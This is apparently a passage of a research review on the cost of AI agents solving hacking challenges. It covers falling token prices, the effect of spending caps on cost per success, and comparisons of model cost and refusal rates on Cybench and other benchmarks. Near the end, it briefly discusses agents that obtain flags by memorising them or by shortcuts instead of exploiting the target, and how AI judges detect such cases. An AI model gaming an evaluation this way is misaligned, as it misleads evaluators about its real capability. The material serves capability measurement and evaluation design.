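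Buyers save much more by switching to new models, which tend to offer more capability for a similar price. To measure this saving, Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single scale of capability and estimated how the price per token changed for a fixed level of capability. It fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The price did not fall from January to July 2026.

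The estimate also depends on which benchmarks are included. Zhu's scale uses ten benchmarks to link older and newer models, and six of them showed signs that models might have seen the questions in training. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the distances between them, and the estimated fall became 29% to 32% a year, depending on the statistical method.

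Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorts models into price tiers and finds similar rates. Token prices fell 47% a year for economy models, halving every 1.10 years, and 36% a year for mid-tier models, halving every 1.55 years.

Epoch AI, a research institute, found much faster price falls in data that ends in February 2025. It tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match an older model's score on a benchmark. In March 2023, the cheapest model that could match GPT-4's score on the GPQA-Diamond science questions cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 exceeded that score at $0.12 per million tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the price of matching GPT-4's score fell 40-fold per year, and that the rate for other benchmarks and scores ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year. The fastest falls came in the last year of the data, so Epoch AI is less sure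 that they will last.

The price per token doesn't measure how many tokens a model needs. Gundlach and colleagues therefore multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a whole benchmark by the lowest prices available at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold per year among the models that offered the best score for their price. Among all models, it fell almost half as fast.

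Gundlach and colleagues found that, over the same period, the cost of running the leading models on these benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold per year because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles. In his talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI explains that a reasoning model does better the more one spends on it, while any given level of performance quickly gets cheaper. On GPQA-Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the benchmark constant.

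Newer models can also need fewer tokens for the same result. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. To solve about 27% of them, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million in December. The number of tokens, T, fell almost ninefold, but the price per token, p, rose almost threefold, so the cost fell only about threefold.

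*The Plunging Price of Thought*, a report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, gives the most recent estimate that counts tokens. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the report found that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen by 47% per quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold per year. The cost of a given score fell fastest just after a model first reached it, by 66% per quarter (about 75-fold per year). Two years later, it was falling by 32% per quarter (about 5-fold per year).

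Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives an example from the same report. Answering GPQA-Diamond questions with 81% accuracy cost about $0.30 each with o3 and, less than 18 months later, $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model. Emberson and Roodman warn that companies may train models specifically for well-known benchmarks, and that real users save less because they don't constantly switch to the cheapest model.

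Erol and colleagues tracked the cost of a correct answer between May 2024 and February 2025. For hard mathematics, Gundlach and colleagues quote the results as a 24.5-fold fall per year on the MATH 500 problems, which is a halving every 2.6 months, and a 3.23-fold fall per year on the harder AIME problems, which is a halving every 7.1 months.

Irregular illustrates the problem of changing prices with a challenge that costs $500 to solve today and might cost $50 in a year. The table applies each published rate to this $500 challenge.

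| Estimate | What fell in price | Fall per year | Cost after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, individual models | Tokens of the same model | 7% | $465 |
| Zhu, constant capability | Tokens of equally capable models | About 40% | $300 |
| Erol and colleagues, AIME | A correct answer | 3.23-fold | $155 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold | $50 to $100 |
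| Emberson and Roodman, as reported by Hindustan Times | A fixed score | 13-fold | $38 |
| Erol and colleagues, MATH 500 | A correct answer | 24.5-fold | $20 |
| Epoch AI | Tokens of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold | $0.56 to $56 |

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from the choice of models. Epoch AI, like Emberson and Roodman, assumes a buyer who always picks the cheapest model that is good enough, whereas Zhu's main estimate covers all the models on sale. But Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest token from any model above a given capability level. That price fell by only 37% a year for a middling level and 57% for a higher one, still far slower than Epoch AI's slowest rate of 89% a year (a ninefold fall).

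The time period probably explains more of the difference between the estimates. Epoch AI's data begin when GPT-3 and GPT-4 had few competitors and prices were very high. Zhu's estimates start in January 2025, after most of the early fall in prices.

Counting tokens per task can raise or lower the estimated fall in cost. Gundlach and colleagues say it lowered their estimate, because the reasoning models that appeared in 2024 and 2025 used many more tokens than their predecessors. It raises the estimate in the FrontierMath example, where the cost of the result fell even though the price per token rose. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but had token counts from only one point in time, July or August 2026. The results were too uncertain to show whether the price rose or fell, and Zhu withdrew a claim about them made in an earlier version. They cover only 14 of the 87 models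 that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data, so they don't contradict the 13-fold figure.

How fast costs fall also depends on difficulty. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores fell 31-fold per year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. This fits Emberson and Roodman's finding that new capabilities get cheaper fastest. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that a company can charge a premium for an ability that no competitor offers yet.

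Erol and colleagues' rates of decline also depend on their human expert's fee. When a model first solves a problem that only the expert could solve before, the cost drops from that fee to the model's bill, so some of the fall comes from models solving more problems.

Only some of these savings come from better methods. Gundlach and colleagues removed the effects of cheaper hardware and, by looking only at open-weight models, most of the effect of competition. Prices still fell about threefold per year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 1.54-fold to 6.75-fold for this remaining fall. It adds that developers can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on its training, for example through distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. An attacker who buys tokens benefits equally from a price drop whatever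 its cause, but the cause matters for forecasts because profit margins can't shrink forever.

### Do these rates apply to hacking?

None of the estimates measures hacking separately. Epoch AI, Erol, Gundlach, and Emberson and Roodman used tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and games, while Zhu merged 64 benchmarks into one scale.

Providers charge the same price per token whatever the task, so that price applies directly to hacking. Token counts and solve rates from other tasks are a less reliable guide. A model that has learned to answer science questions with less reasoning may still need as many commands to break into a server. The closest comparison is SWE-bench Verified, on which agents fix bugs in real software over many turns. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar average fall there, but with data for only 19 models and much greater uncertainty.

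Refusals could also slow the fall in cost per solved challenge. In *Beyond Success Rate*, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 90.6% of its runs on Cybench and solved 9.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused every run. When a new model refuses the challenges, its price per token doesn't affect the cost of solving them, and an attacker has to stay with an older model or find one that complies.

It is hard to tell from published results how the cost per solve has changed, as Cybench figures from two different years show. The totals on Princeton's leaderboard of early 2025 work out to about $0.59 per solve with o3-mini (at its provisional price) and $1.61 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 2026, *Beyond Success Rate* reported $1.16 with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's average is higher than o3-mini's, but it includes many harder challenges, since GPT-5.5 solved about 37 of 39 and o3-mini solved 10 of 40. The harnesses and limits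 also differed. To know whether the ten challenges that o3-mini solved became cheaper, one would need GPT-5.5's cost on those ten.

Irregular's comparison of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 has the same problem, because the newer model also solved more challenges.

For a challenge that models already solve, a reasonable guess is that the cost of solving it falls 5-fold to 10-fold per year. This guess accounts for the number of tokens used as well as their price, and the rate is similar across mathematics, science and software. It does not apply to the average cost of everything the newest model can solve, because that average can rise even when each individual challenge gets cheaper.

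### Reporting tokens as well as dollars

Irregular recommends that evaluators either repeat their tests regularly or publish token counts next to the dollar costs, so that readers can adjust old figures to new prices. Gundlach and colleagues' study relied on Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on each benchmark, and on prices from archived web pages. Old prices often survive in such archives, but nobody else can reconstruct token counts that an evaluator doesn't publish.

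A run's total token count is not enough to work out its cost. The 50-turn run described above used 2.575 million tokens: 100,000 of fresh input, 2.45 million of cached input and 25,000 of output. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, it would cost about $1.88 if cached input is again billed at a tenth of the fresh input price, and $10.70 if there is no discount.

*Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) proves that for some pairs of tasks, which one is more expensive depends on the ratio of the input price to the output price. For example, suppose one task needs a million input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, and another needs 200,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the first task costs $3.15 and the second $2.10. If all the input comes from the cache at a tenth of the price, the first costs $0.45 and the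 second $1.56.

Token counts can be repriced only for the model that produced them. Applying GPT-5.2's price to o4-mini's 43 million FrontierMath tokens would make the cost appear to have nearly tripled, when it actually fell to a third. Because the price of an individual model falls slowly, repricing its old results usually changes them little. To find out what a challenge costs after a year of new models, an evaluator has to run the new models on it.

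## How the spending cap changes the result

A run in which the agent neither finds the flag nor gives up could continue indefinitely. Evaluators therefore set a spending cap, a limit in dollars, tokens or turns at which they stop a run and count it as failed. For any given set of runs, a higher cap can raise the solve rate but not lower it. The cost per success can rise or fall, because evaluators also pay more for the runs that still fail.

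Let A(b) be the average spend per run under a cap of b dollars, and R(b) the share of runs that find the flag by the time they have cost b. The expected cost per success is then

v(b) = A(b) / R(b)

Suppose an agent attempts one challenge in ten separate runs. It finds the flag in one run after spending $2, in four runs after spending $5 each, and in one run after spending $30. In the other four runs, it would never find the flag, however long it continued.

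| Cap per run | Total spent | Solve rate (share of runs) | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $20 | 10% | $20.00 |
| $5 | $47 | 50% | $9.40 |
| $10 | $72 | 50% | $14.40 |
| $30 | $172 | 60% | $28.67 |
| $100 | $452 | 60% | $75.33 |

Under the $5 cap, for example, one run costs $2 and nine cost $5 each, for a total of $47 for five solves. The agent, the challenge and the prices are the same in every row, but the highest cost per success is eight times the lowest.

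### The cheapest place to stop

Raising the cap from $2 to $5 adds $27 to the total cost, because nine runs each cost another $3. This produces four more solves at $6.75 each, compared with $20 per solve under the $2 cap. Raising the cap from $5 to $30 adds $125 and produces only one more solve. The same $125 spent on new runs with a $5 cap would produce about 13 solves on average.

It is therefore worth continuing a run only while the next dollar is likelier to bring a solve than a dollar spent on fresh runs. Let h(b) be the chance, per extra dollar, that a run still going at b finds the flag. A slightly higher cap lowers the cost per success whenever

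h(b) > R(b) / A(b)

The right-hand side is the number of solves per dollar on fresh runs, or 1/v(b). The two sides are equal at the lowest point of a smooth curve, but with only ten runs the curve is jagged. A $3 cap would give $29 per success, more than a $2 or $5 cap, so an evaluator who stopped at the first rise would miss the cheapest cap. Choosing the cheapest cap after seeing the results also makes the cost look a little too low, because that cap's low cost is partly luck. Evaluators could avoid this by choosing the cap on one set of runs and calculating the cost on another.

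The cap may have had a large effect on the $965 per success that Irregular reported for its network attack. Successful runs cost $7.15 on average, and failed ones about $41.60. If every successful run had cost $15 or less, a $15 cap would have cut the cost per success to at most about $350 without losing any successes.

Irregular itself criticises fixed limits on the number of iterations, because the results then depend on an arbitrary limit as well as the model's ability. It suggests basing the cut-off on a relevant attacker's budget. But that budget limits total spending, and the attacker can still choose how to divide it between runs. In the example above, one long $30 run has a 60% chance of success, while six fresh runs capped at $5 each have a 98% chance.

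Restarting works well in this example because half of all runs succeed for $5 or less. If every route to the flag cost at least $30, six runs of $5 would all fail. The best cap therefore depends on the minimum an agent must spend to solve a challenge, which the evaluator may not know in advance.

### The AISI and Irregular budget study

AISI published a study of this effect with Irregular in March 2026. According to AISI, a larger budget rarely changed the results of hacking tests until recently, because models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. Each organisation ran leading models from before and during November 2025 on some of its private challenges. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's harness compacted transcripts that grew too long, and Irregular did something similar.

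Both older and newer models solved more with the larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more and kept improving for longer. They benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is usual in the field. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Those late solves have two possible explanations. Some tasks may need a long run, so a 10-million-token cap makes them look impossible. Others may have a small chance of being solved at any point in the run, and a lucky solve is likely to come late because four fifths of a 50-million-token run comes after the first 10 million. On those tasks, several shorter runs would do about as well as one long run. The 8% figure alone is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

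Runs with large token budgets cost less than one might expect. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A run that used all 50 million tokens therefore cost less than $1.20 per million, which suggests that most of its input came from the cache. Irregular's average cost per run was under $1 for easier challenges and up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, but approached $100 for a few of the hardest. A full evaluation is still expensive because it requires many tasks and several runs of each.

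In AISI's tests, the success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI imagines a model that succeeds in 5% of runs with a budget of 2 million tokens and in 30% with 50 million. With the smaller budget, each success takes about 40 million tokens on average. With the larger one, it takes about 130 million if the success rate rises evenly with each doubling. The larger budget therefore gives six times the success rate at about three times the tokens per success. The difference in dollars would be smaller, because longer runs use more cached text, which is cheaper.

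AISI and Irregular also calculated the cost per success on difficult challenges at a range of budgets. As the budget increased, the cost fell at first, with more runs reaching the flag, and then rose. AISI had expected the rise, because beyond some point extra tokens mostly prolong runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or cannot solve the problem. It advises evaluators to look for the budget with the lowest cost per success, which it says can maximise the estimate of a model's capability without overspending.

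The spending cap with the lowest cost per solved challenge is useful for measuring cost, but not necessarily ability. In the ten-run example, that cap is $5, but the solve rate is higher at $30. To learn whether a model can solve a challenge at all, an evaluator has to pay for runs that go well past the cap with the lowest cost per solve.

AISI notes that its results cover only hacking tasks, that the curves could shift with more runs, and that it cannot say precisely how much of the gain comes from the models and how much from the harness. Tests by METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, suggest that the gains may not continue at high budgets on all software engineering tasks.

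### Why hard challenges reach the cap first

AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, gives better evidence that some challenges need long runs. For each of 78 capture-the-flag tasks, it compares the time a skilled human would take with the fewest tokens that any of 11 models used in a successful run. The tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to the human time. Across these and a set of software tasks, a job that takes a human a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, and an hour-long job takes millions. The variation around this trend is large, but a low cap still tends to remove the longest tasks first.

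The spending cap affects estimates of what models can do. AISI calculated how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete with an 80% chance of success. For the best current models, this was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models from the past year, the trend in this task length was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

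Even a cap of 50 million tokens may cut off some solves. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) analysed ten models on 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, with five runs per task, and found that all ten were still improving at that cap. However, their threshold for "still improving" was low. It required a gain of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured from 25 million to 50 million tokens. With 355 runs per model, two solves in that range would be enough.

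Evidence from simulated company networks is mixed on whether performance levels off as the budget grows. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance kept rising. In McFadyen and colleagues' later data on a 32-step network attack, two of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off before the 100-million-token cap. Sonnet 4.5 probably couldn't get any further, whereas Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

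On other tests, a higher cap raises the cost but barely improves scores. McFadyen and colleagues found that going from 16 million to 30 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, raised scores by only 0.3 percentage points.

They also tested whether a fixed budget is better spent on one long run or ten short ones, though not on hacking tasks. The closest tasks were those in TerminalBench, where agents work at a command line. One run with 10 million tokens solved 65.7% of the tasks on average. Ten runs with a million tokens each solved 72.0%, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. Splitting the budget began to help only when the total reached somewhere between 5 million and 10 million tokens, or at least half a million per short run. The newest models gained less from splitting, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

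### Caps in use

Published evaluations use very different spending caps, and some of the lowest are still used for the latest models. Several groups that test agents developed at New York University allow $3 per attempt. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) used this cap with three older models on NYU CTF Bench and in live contests. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) applied it to six leading models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Alias Robotics allows more on CAIBench, its collection of security tests. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) lists CAIBench's limits as $40 per challenge and three attempts, each with up to 245 minutes and 300 interactions.

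| Evaluator | Limit |
|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, InterCode-CTF | 10 turns |
| Shao and Chen's group | 30 rounds |
| Inspect Evals, InterCode-CTF | 50 messages or 3 wrong submissions |
| Lee and colleagues | About $3 per attempt |
| Milner and colleagues | $3 per attempt |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | $40 per challenge, 300 interactions per attempt |
| Irregular | 100 or 1,000 iterations |
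| AISI | 2.5 million tokens, later 50 million |

These limits are hard to compare because they use different units. In the illustrative run from the previous section, each turn adds 2,000 tokens and the model rereads the whole transcript. If the harness never shortens the transcript, the run would reach 2.5 million tokens after 49 turns and 50 million after 222, so a token limit 20 times as high allows only about 4.5 times as many turns. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, a $3 cap would stop the run after 67 turns with a typical cache discount, but after 25 without one.

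CTFusion shows how often a low cap ends an attempt. Lee and colleagues recorded 3,024 attempts on NYU CTF Bench, of which 158 found the flag. Of the failures, 1,296 (45%) reached the $3 cap, 870 ended because the program hung, and 700 ended because the agent gave up. A higher cap could have helped only the 1,296 attempts that reached the $3 limit, and nobody knows how many of those would have succeeded.

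The paper doesn't report the cost per success, but the counts place it roughly between $25 and $57. The attempts that reached the $3 cap cost about $3,900 in total, or $25 per success. The figure would be $57 if every other attempt had also cost $3.

The share of failures caused by the cap also varied by agent. It was 58% for EnIGMA, which tends to explore at length, and 34% for D-CIPHER, whose programs hung more often. EnIGMA still solved more challenges, and it had more unfinished runs that might have succeeded under a higher cap.

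The $3 cap may matter on Cybench too. The median model in Milner and colleagues' test recovered the flag in 36% of its Cybench runs. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that alias2, one of Alias Robotics' own models, solved 25 of 33 Cybench challenges (76%) with the $40 limit. The harnesses, models and number of attempts also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the cap.

### Comparing models under one cap

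Even when every model gets the same cap, the unit of the cap affects the result. Suppose two models each need a million tokens to solve a challenge, and one costs $5 per million tokens while the other costs 50 cents. A $3 cap stops only the expensive model. A token cap can have the opposite effect. If the expensive model needs 400,000 tokens and the cheap one needs 4 million, both would solve the challenge for $2, but a cap of a million tokens would stop only the cheap one. Similarly, a turn limit helps models that do more in each turn, and a time limit helps those that respond quickly.

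The cap can also reverse a ranking by cost. Suppose a cheap model finds the flag after 20 cents in 10% of its runs, and an expensive model finds it after $4 in 60% of its runs. All other runs continue until they reach the cap.

| Cap per run | Cheap model: cost per success | Expensive model: cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $3 for both | $27.20 | No successes |
| $5 for both | $45.20 | $7.33 |
| Each model's cheapest cap ($0.20 and $4) | $2.00 | $6.67 |

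With a $3 cap, the expensive model appears unable to solve the challenge. With a $5 cap, it appears to cost one-sixth as much per success as the cheap model, because the cheap model spends almost $5 on each failed run. Someone who could restart at any time would stop each of the cheap model's runs after 20 cents and pay $2 per success. A comparison of costs should therefore use the cap that gives each model its lowest cost per success, while a comparison of ability should give all models the same large budget.

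### What to publish

AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, money and time. Readers can see from those limits that a low cap may have caused a low score, but not whether it did. To judge that, they also need the number of runs that reached the cap, counted separately from runs in which the agent gave up or the harness failed.

The most useful record is the cost at which each run ended and why. For the ten-run example, this would be a list of ten amounts with the six solves marked, from which readers could calculate the solve rate and the cost per success under any lower cap. *Beyond Success Rate* replays its runs this way. The calculation doesn't work for higher caps, since a run that stopped at $5 doesn't show what would have happened at $30. Runs with a high cap are therefore more informative than runs with a low one.

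METR (2026) points out that cutting a long run short in such replays is equivalent to a run with a small budget only if the agent would have acted the same way in both. An agent that knows it has $5 may try a quick guess first, while one with $30 may begin by studying the program. METR recommends telling agents their budget, but says it is unclear how much this changes the results in practice. If agents know their budgets, an evaluator needs separate runs at each cap to measure the curve accurately.

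## Ranking models by cost per solved challenge

The papers introducing two harnesses, EnIGMA (2024) and D-CIPHER (2025), report the mean cost of solved runs for each model. EnIGMA runs one agent with interactive tools such as a debugger. In D-CIPHER, a planner assigns tasks to executors. Each executor starts with an empty transcript and returns only a short summary, so the models reread less text. *D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao et al., 2025) compares the two harnesses on three sets of challenges, including one from the training platform Hack The Box, and takes EnIGMA's figures from the EnIGMA paper.

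| Benchmark and model | EnIGMA: solved, mean cost of solved runs | D-CIPHER: solved, mean cost of solved runs |
|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF Bench, GPT-4o | 9.5%, $0.62 | 10.5%, $0.22 |
| NYU CTF Bench, GPT-4 Turbo | 7.0%, $0.79 | 6.5%, $0.46 |
| NYU CTF Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5%, $0.35 | 19.0%, $0.52 |
| Cybench, GPT-4o | 12.5%, $0.61 | 12.5%, $0.08 |
| Cybench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0%, $0.91 | 22.5%, $0.30 |
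| Hack The Box, GPT-4o | 16.3%, $1.71 | 16.0%, $0.16 |
| Hack The Box, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.0%, $0.53 | 44.0%, $0.49 |

Udeshi and colleagues say that D-CIPHER lowered the cost by a factor of 2 to 10 with GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo while solving more challenges. The figures roughly support the claim about cost, but with these two models D-CIPHER solved more challenges in only one of the four comparisons, GPT-4o on NYU CTF Bench.

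These costs are a poor basis for ranking models because they exclude failed runs. In D-CIPHER, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash has a mean cost of a tenth of a cent on NYU CTF Bench, about 500 times less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Gemini solved 5 of the 200 challenges, while Claude solved 38. Each run had a budget of $3, so Claude's 162 failed runs could have cost up to $486 in total, and its expected cost per success could be as high as $13.31. The true figure is probably in the upper part of that range, because Claude's runs most often ended by running out of budget.

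The mean cost of solved runs also rose with the solve rate across three versions of D-CIPHER, so ranking them by lowest cost would put the weakest version first. Without its planner, D-CIPHER with Claude solved 14% of NYU CTF Bench at a mean cost of $0.36. The full system solved 19% at $0.52, and a version without the component that writes the opening prompt solved 22% at $0.74.

### Nine results from one harness

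*Beyond Success Rate* is the fullest published comparison that counts failed runs. It tested each model three times on each of 39 Cybench challenges, using the same simple agent with a command line and Python. Each run allowed up to three flag submissions and, for most models, up to $2.10 of spending.

| Model | Cap per run | Solve rate (share of runs) | Refused runs | Total cost | Published cost per solve | Cost per successful run |
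|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | 7 of 117 | $42.47 | $1.16 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | 0 of 117 | $48.88 | $1.45 | $0.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $2.10 | 79.5% | 10 of 117 | $40.66 | $1.31 | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | 5 of 117 | $94.58 | $3.18 | $1.06 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash, replayed | $0.80 | 76.1% | 0 of 117 | $30.43 | $1.03 | $0.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.10 | 65.8% | 39 of 117 | $36.63 | $1.43 | $0.48 |
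| DeepSeek v4 Pro | $0.75 | 43.9% | 0 of 114 | $64.58 | $3.78 | $1.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | 106 of 117 | $1.55 | $0.42 | $0.14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $2.10 | 0% | 117 of 117 | $1.64 | none | none |

The last column is the expected cost per success, which is the total cost divided by the number of successful runs. The published cost per solve is about three times as high. It is the total divided by the average number of challenges solved in one pass through the set, but the total seems to cover all three passes. Claude Opus 4.8's total was $94.58, and a single pass could have cost at most $81.90 (39 × $2.10).

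The models rank in the same order under either calculation, but the choice changes how they compare with other evaluators' results. On Princeton's leaderboard of early 2025, o3-mini solved ten challenges in a single pass at about $0.59 each. The published figure for GPT-5.5, $1.16 per solve, is about twice that. On the same single-pass basis, GPT-5.5 costs $0.39 per solve, a third less than o3-mini, even though it solved many harder challenges.

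GPT-5.5 has the highest solve rate in the table and, under the $2.10 cap, the lowest cost per success apart from GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused nearly everything. The paper calls DeepSeek v4 Flash the most cost-efficient model, but that holds only for the row in which the researchers replayed DeepSeek's runs and counted any that passed $0.80 as failed. That row compares DeepSeek under a $0.80 cap with GPT-5.5 under the $2.10 cap. Only three of GPT-5.5's successful runs cost more than $0.80. If its refused runs were cheap, it would have cost $0.36 to $0.40 per success under a $0.80 cap, compared with $0.34 for DeepSeek.

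A gap of a few cents could easily be chance. The researchers publish confidence intervals for solve rates but not for costs. Two separate DeepSeek v4 Flash runs on a defensive benchmark give some idea of the noise. The run with a cap of $4.20 cost $39.29 in total, and the run with a cap of $2.10 cost $43.50. Doubling the cap can't make a model cheaper, so something else caused the difference of about a tenth. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek v4 Flash all cost between 39 and 48 cents per solved challenge, and their order could well change in a second test.

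The larger differences are more trustworthy. Claude Opus 4.8 costs more than twice as much per success as any of these four models. DeepSeek v4 Pro, the larger model in the same family as Flash, costs almost four times as much per success as Flash under a similar cap, although its total may include the cost of attempts that crashed and were restarted.

DeepSeek v4 Flash made 145 tool calls per run on average, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5, but it cost only 15% more because its tokens are so cheap.

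### What a higher budget added

The researchers did not tell the agents about the spending cap, so METR's concern about replaying runs of agents that know their budget does not apply here. The table shows the gains from spending more than $0.80 per run on Cybench and on BOTS v1, the defensive benchmark. The brackets show 95% intervals in percentage points, computed by randomly resampling the challenges.

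| Model | Gain on Cybench | Cybench, $0.80 cap → full budget | Gain on BOTS v1 | BOTS v1, $0.80 cap → full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, tested in June | 18.8 [10.3 to 29.1] | 55.6% → 74.4% | 2.6 [0.0 to 7.1] | 91.3% → 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 10.3 [4.3 to 17.1] | 76.1% → 86.3% | 0.0 [0.0 to 0.0] | 73.0% → 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 [0.0 to 6.0] | 91.5% → 94.0% | 6.9 [1.6 to 13.6] | 74.1% → 81.0% |
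| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.0 [0.0 to 0.0] | 43.9% → 43.9% | 4.0 [0.0 to 9.6] | 73.8% → 77.8% |

DeepSeek v4 Pro's zero gain on Cybench is uninformative because its spending cap was $0.75 and there was no later spending to replay. Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most on Cybench and may well have solved more challenges with an even higher cap.

DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending beyond $0.80 totaled $18.45 and brought 12 more successful runs, at $1.54 each. That is more than four times its average cost per success under the lower cap. New short runs would have been a better use of the money only if DeepSeek can also quickly solve the challenges behind those 12 late successes.

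BOTS v1 is a public investigation exercise by the software company Splunk. The agent searches a fictional company's logs to investigate a website defacement and a ransomware attack, and answers 31 questions worth 10,300 points in total. After a wrong answer, the agent gets a hint, which reduces the points for a later correct answer. The researchers added the fees for outside lookups to the token cost and calculated the cost per 1,000 points.

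Claude Opus 4.8 was the best and cheapest model on this test, earning 93.9% of the points at $2.98 per 1,000 points. GPT-5.5 earned 81.0% at $6.76. Opus cost less than half as much per point as GPT-5.5 here, but almost three times as much per solve on Cybench.

Opus made 603 tool calls over the whole test and GPT-5.5 made 1,481. According to *Beyond Success Rate*, extra spending on Cybench buys more exploration and more chances to recover from false starts, but on BOTS v1 it often buys more searches after the agent has missed the important field in the logs. When the researchers doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending cap to $4.20, its score went from 73.0% to 73.9%, and the interval for the change ran from −4.9 to 6.9 points. Cost rankings on capture-the-flag challenges are therefore a poor guide to which model a security team should buy for investigations.

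### Refusals make a model look cheap

GPT-5.6 Sol has by far the lowest cost per success in the Cybench table, at 14 cents. It solved the challenge in all 11 runs that it did not refuse. The harness treated a reply as a refusal if the provider's filter blocked it, or if it used no tool and contained a typical apology or policy phrase. The first refusal normally ended the run.

Refused runs lower the solve rate but hardly affect the cost per success, C / R. If a model refuses a random half of its runs and a refusal costs nothing, C and R both halve and the ratio stays the same. GPT-5.6 Terra refused a third of its runs, which lowered its solve rate to 65.8%, but its cost per success is about the same as DeepSeek v4 Flash's.

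Models rarely refuse at random, though. If a model refuses the challenges that look most dangerous, and those are also the hardest, the remaining runs are easier and the cost per success drops. Sol's 14 cents per success may be an example. A later test suggests that its perfect record on the runs it didn't refuse did not reflect its ability on the whole set.

The researchers repeated the test in late July 2026, after their account had passed the first tier of OpenAI's identity verification. Sol then solved the challenge in 87.2% of its runs, up from 9.4%, and Terra in 85.5%, up from 65.8%. A change in policy is the obvious explanation, but the researchers caution that other things may have changed too. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 79.5% to 72.6% on Cybench, and all three models did worse on BOTS v1, where refusals had not been a problem. The paper's tables give no costs for the repeated runs, so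 it is unclear how Sol would rank by cost when it does not refuse.

The rows for Fable and for Sol before verification therefore reflect the two companies' policies, and neither belongs in a ranking of skill or cost. Refusals have only a small effect on GPT-5.5's row, although they account for all seven of its failures.

Refusals have a similar effect in Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), the test of finding and patching bugs, which counts them as failures. It lists Claude Opus 5.5 twice. The ordinary entry passes 55.36% of tests at $2.85 per test, or $5.15 per pass. An entry marked "CVP", which probably stands for Anthropic's programme for verified security users, passes 74.58% at $4.17 per test, or $5.59 per pass. Ranking by cost per pass therefore puts the ordinary entry slightly ahead, even though it fails far more often.

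### Memorised and shortcut solves

An agent that remembers a flag or finds it by accident also looks cheap. Suppose an agent attempts 20 challenges once each. It solves ten for $1 each and fails the other ten at $2 each, so its cost per solve is $3. Now suppose it remembers the flags for five of the challenges it failed, which turns five $2 failures into 5-cent solves. The total cost falls from $30 to $20.25, the number of solves rises from 10 to 15, and the cost per solve falls to $1.35.

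Milner and colleagues tried to measure how often agents get flags by some means other than an attack. Their software found where the flag first appeared in the record of each run. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then decided whether the agent had exploited the target before that point. Security researchers checked 92 of the results and agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine solve" verdicts and 86.7% of the verdicts that no exploit had occurred.

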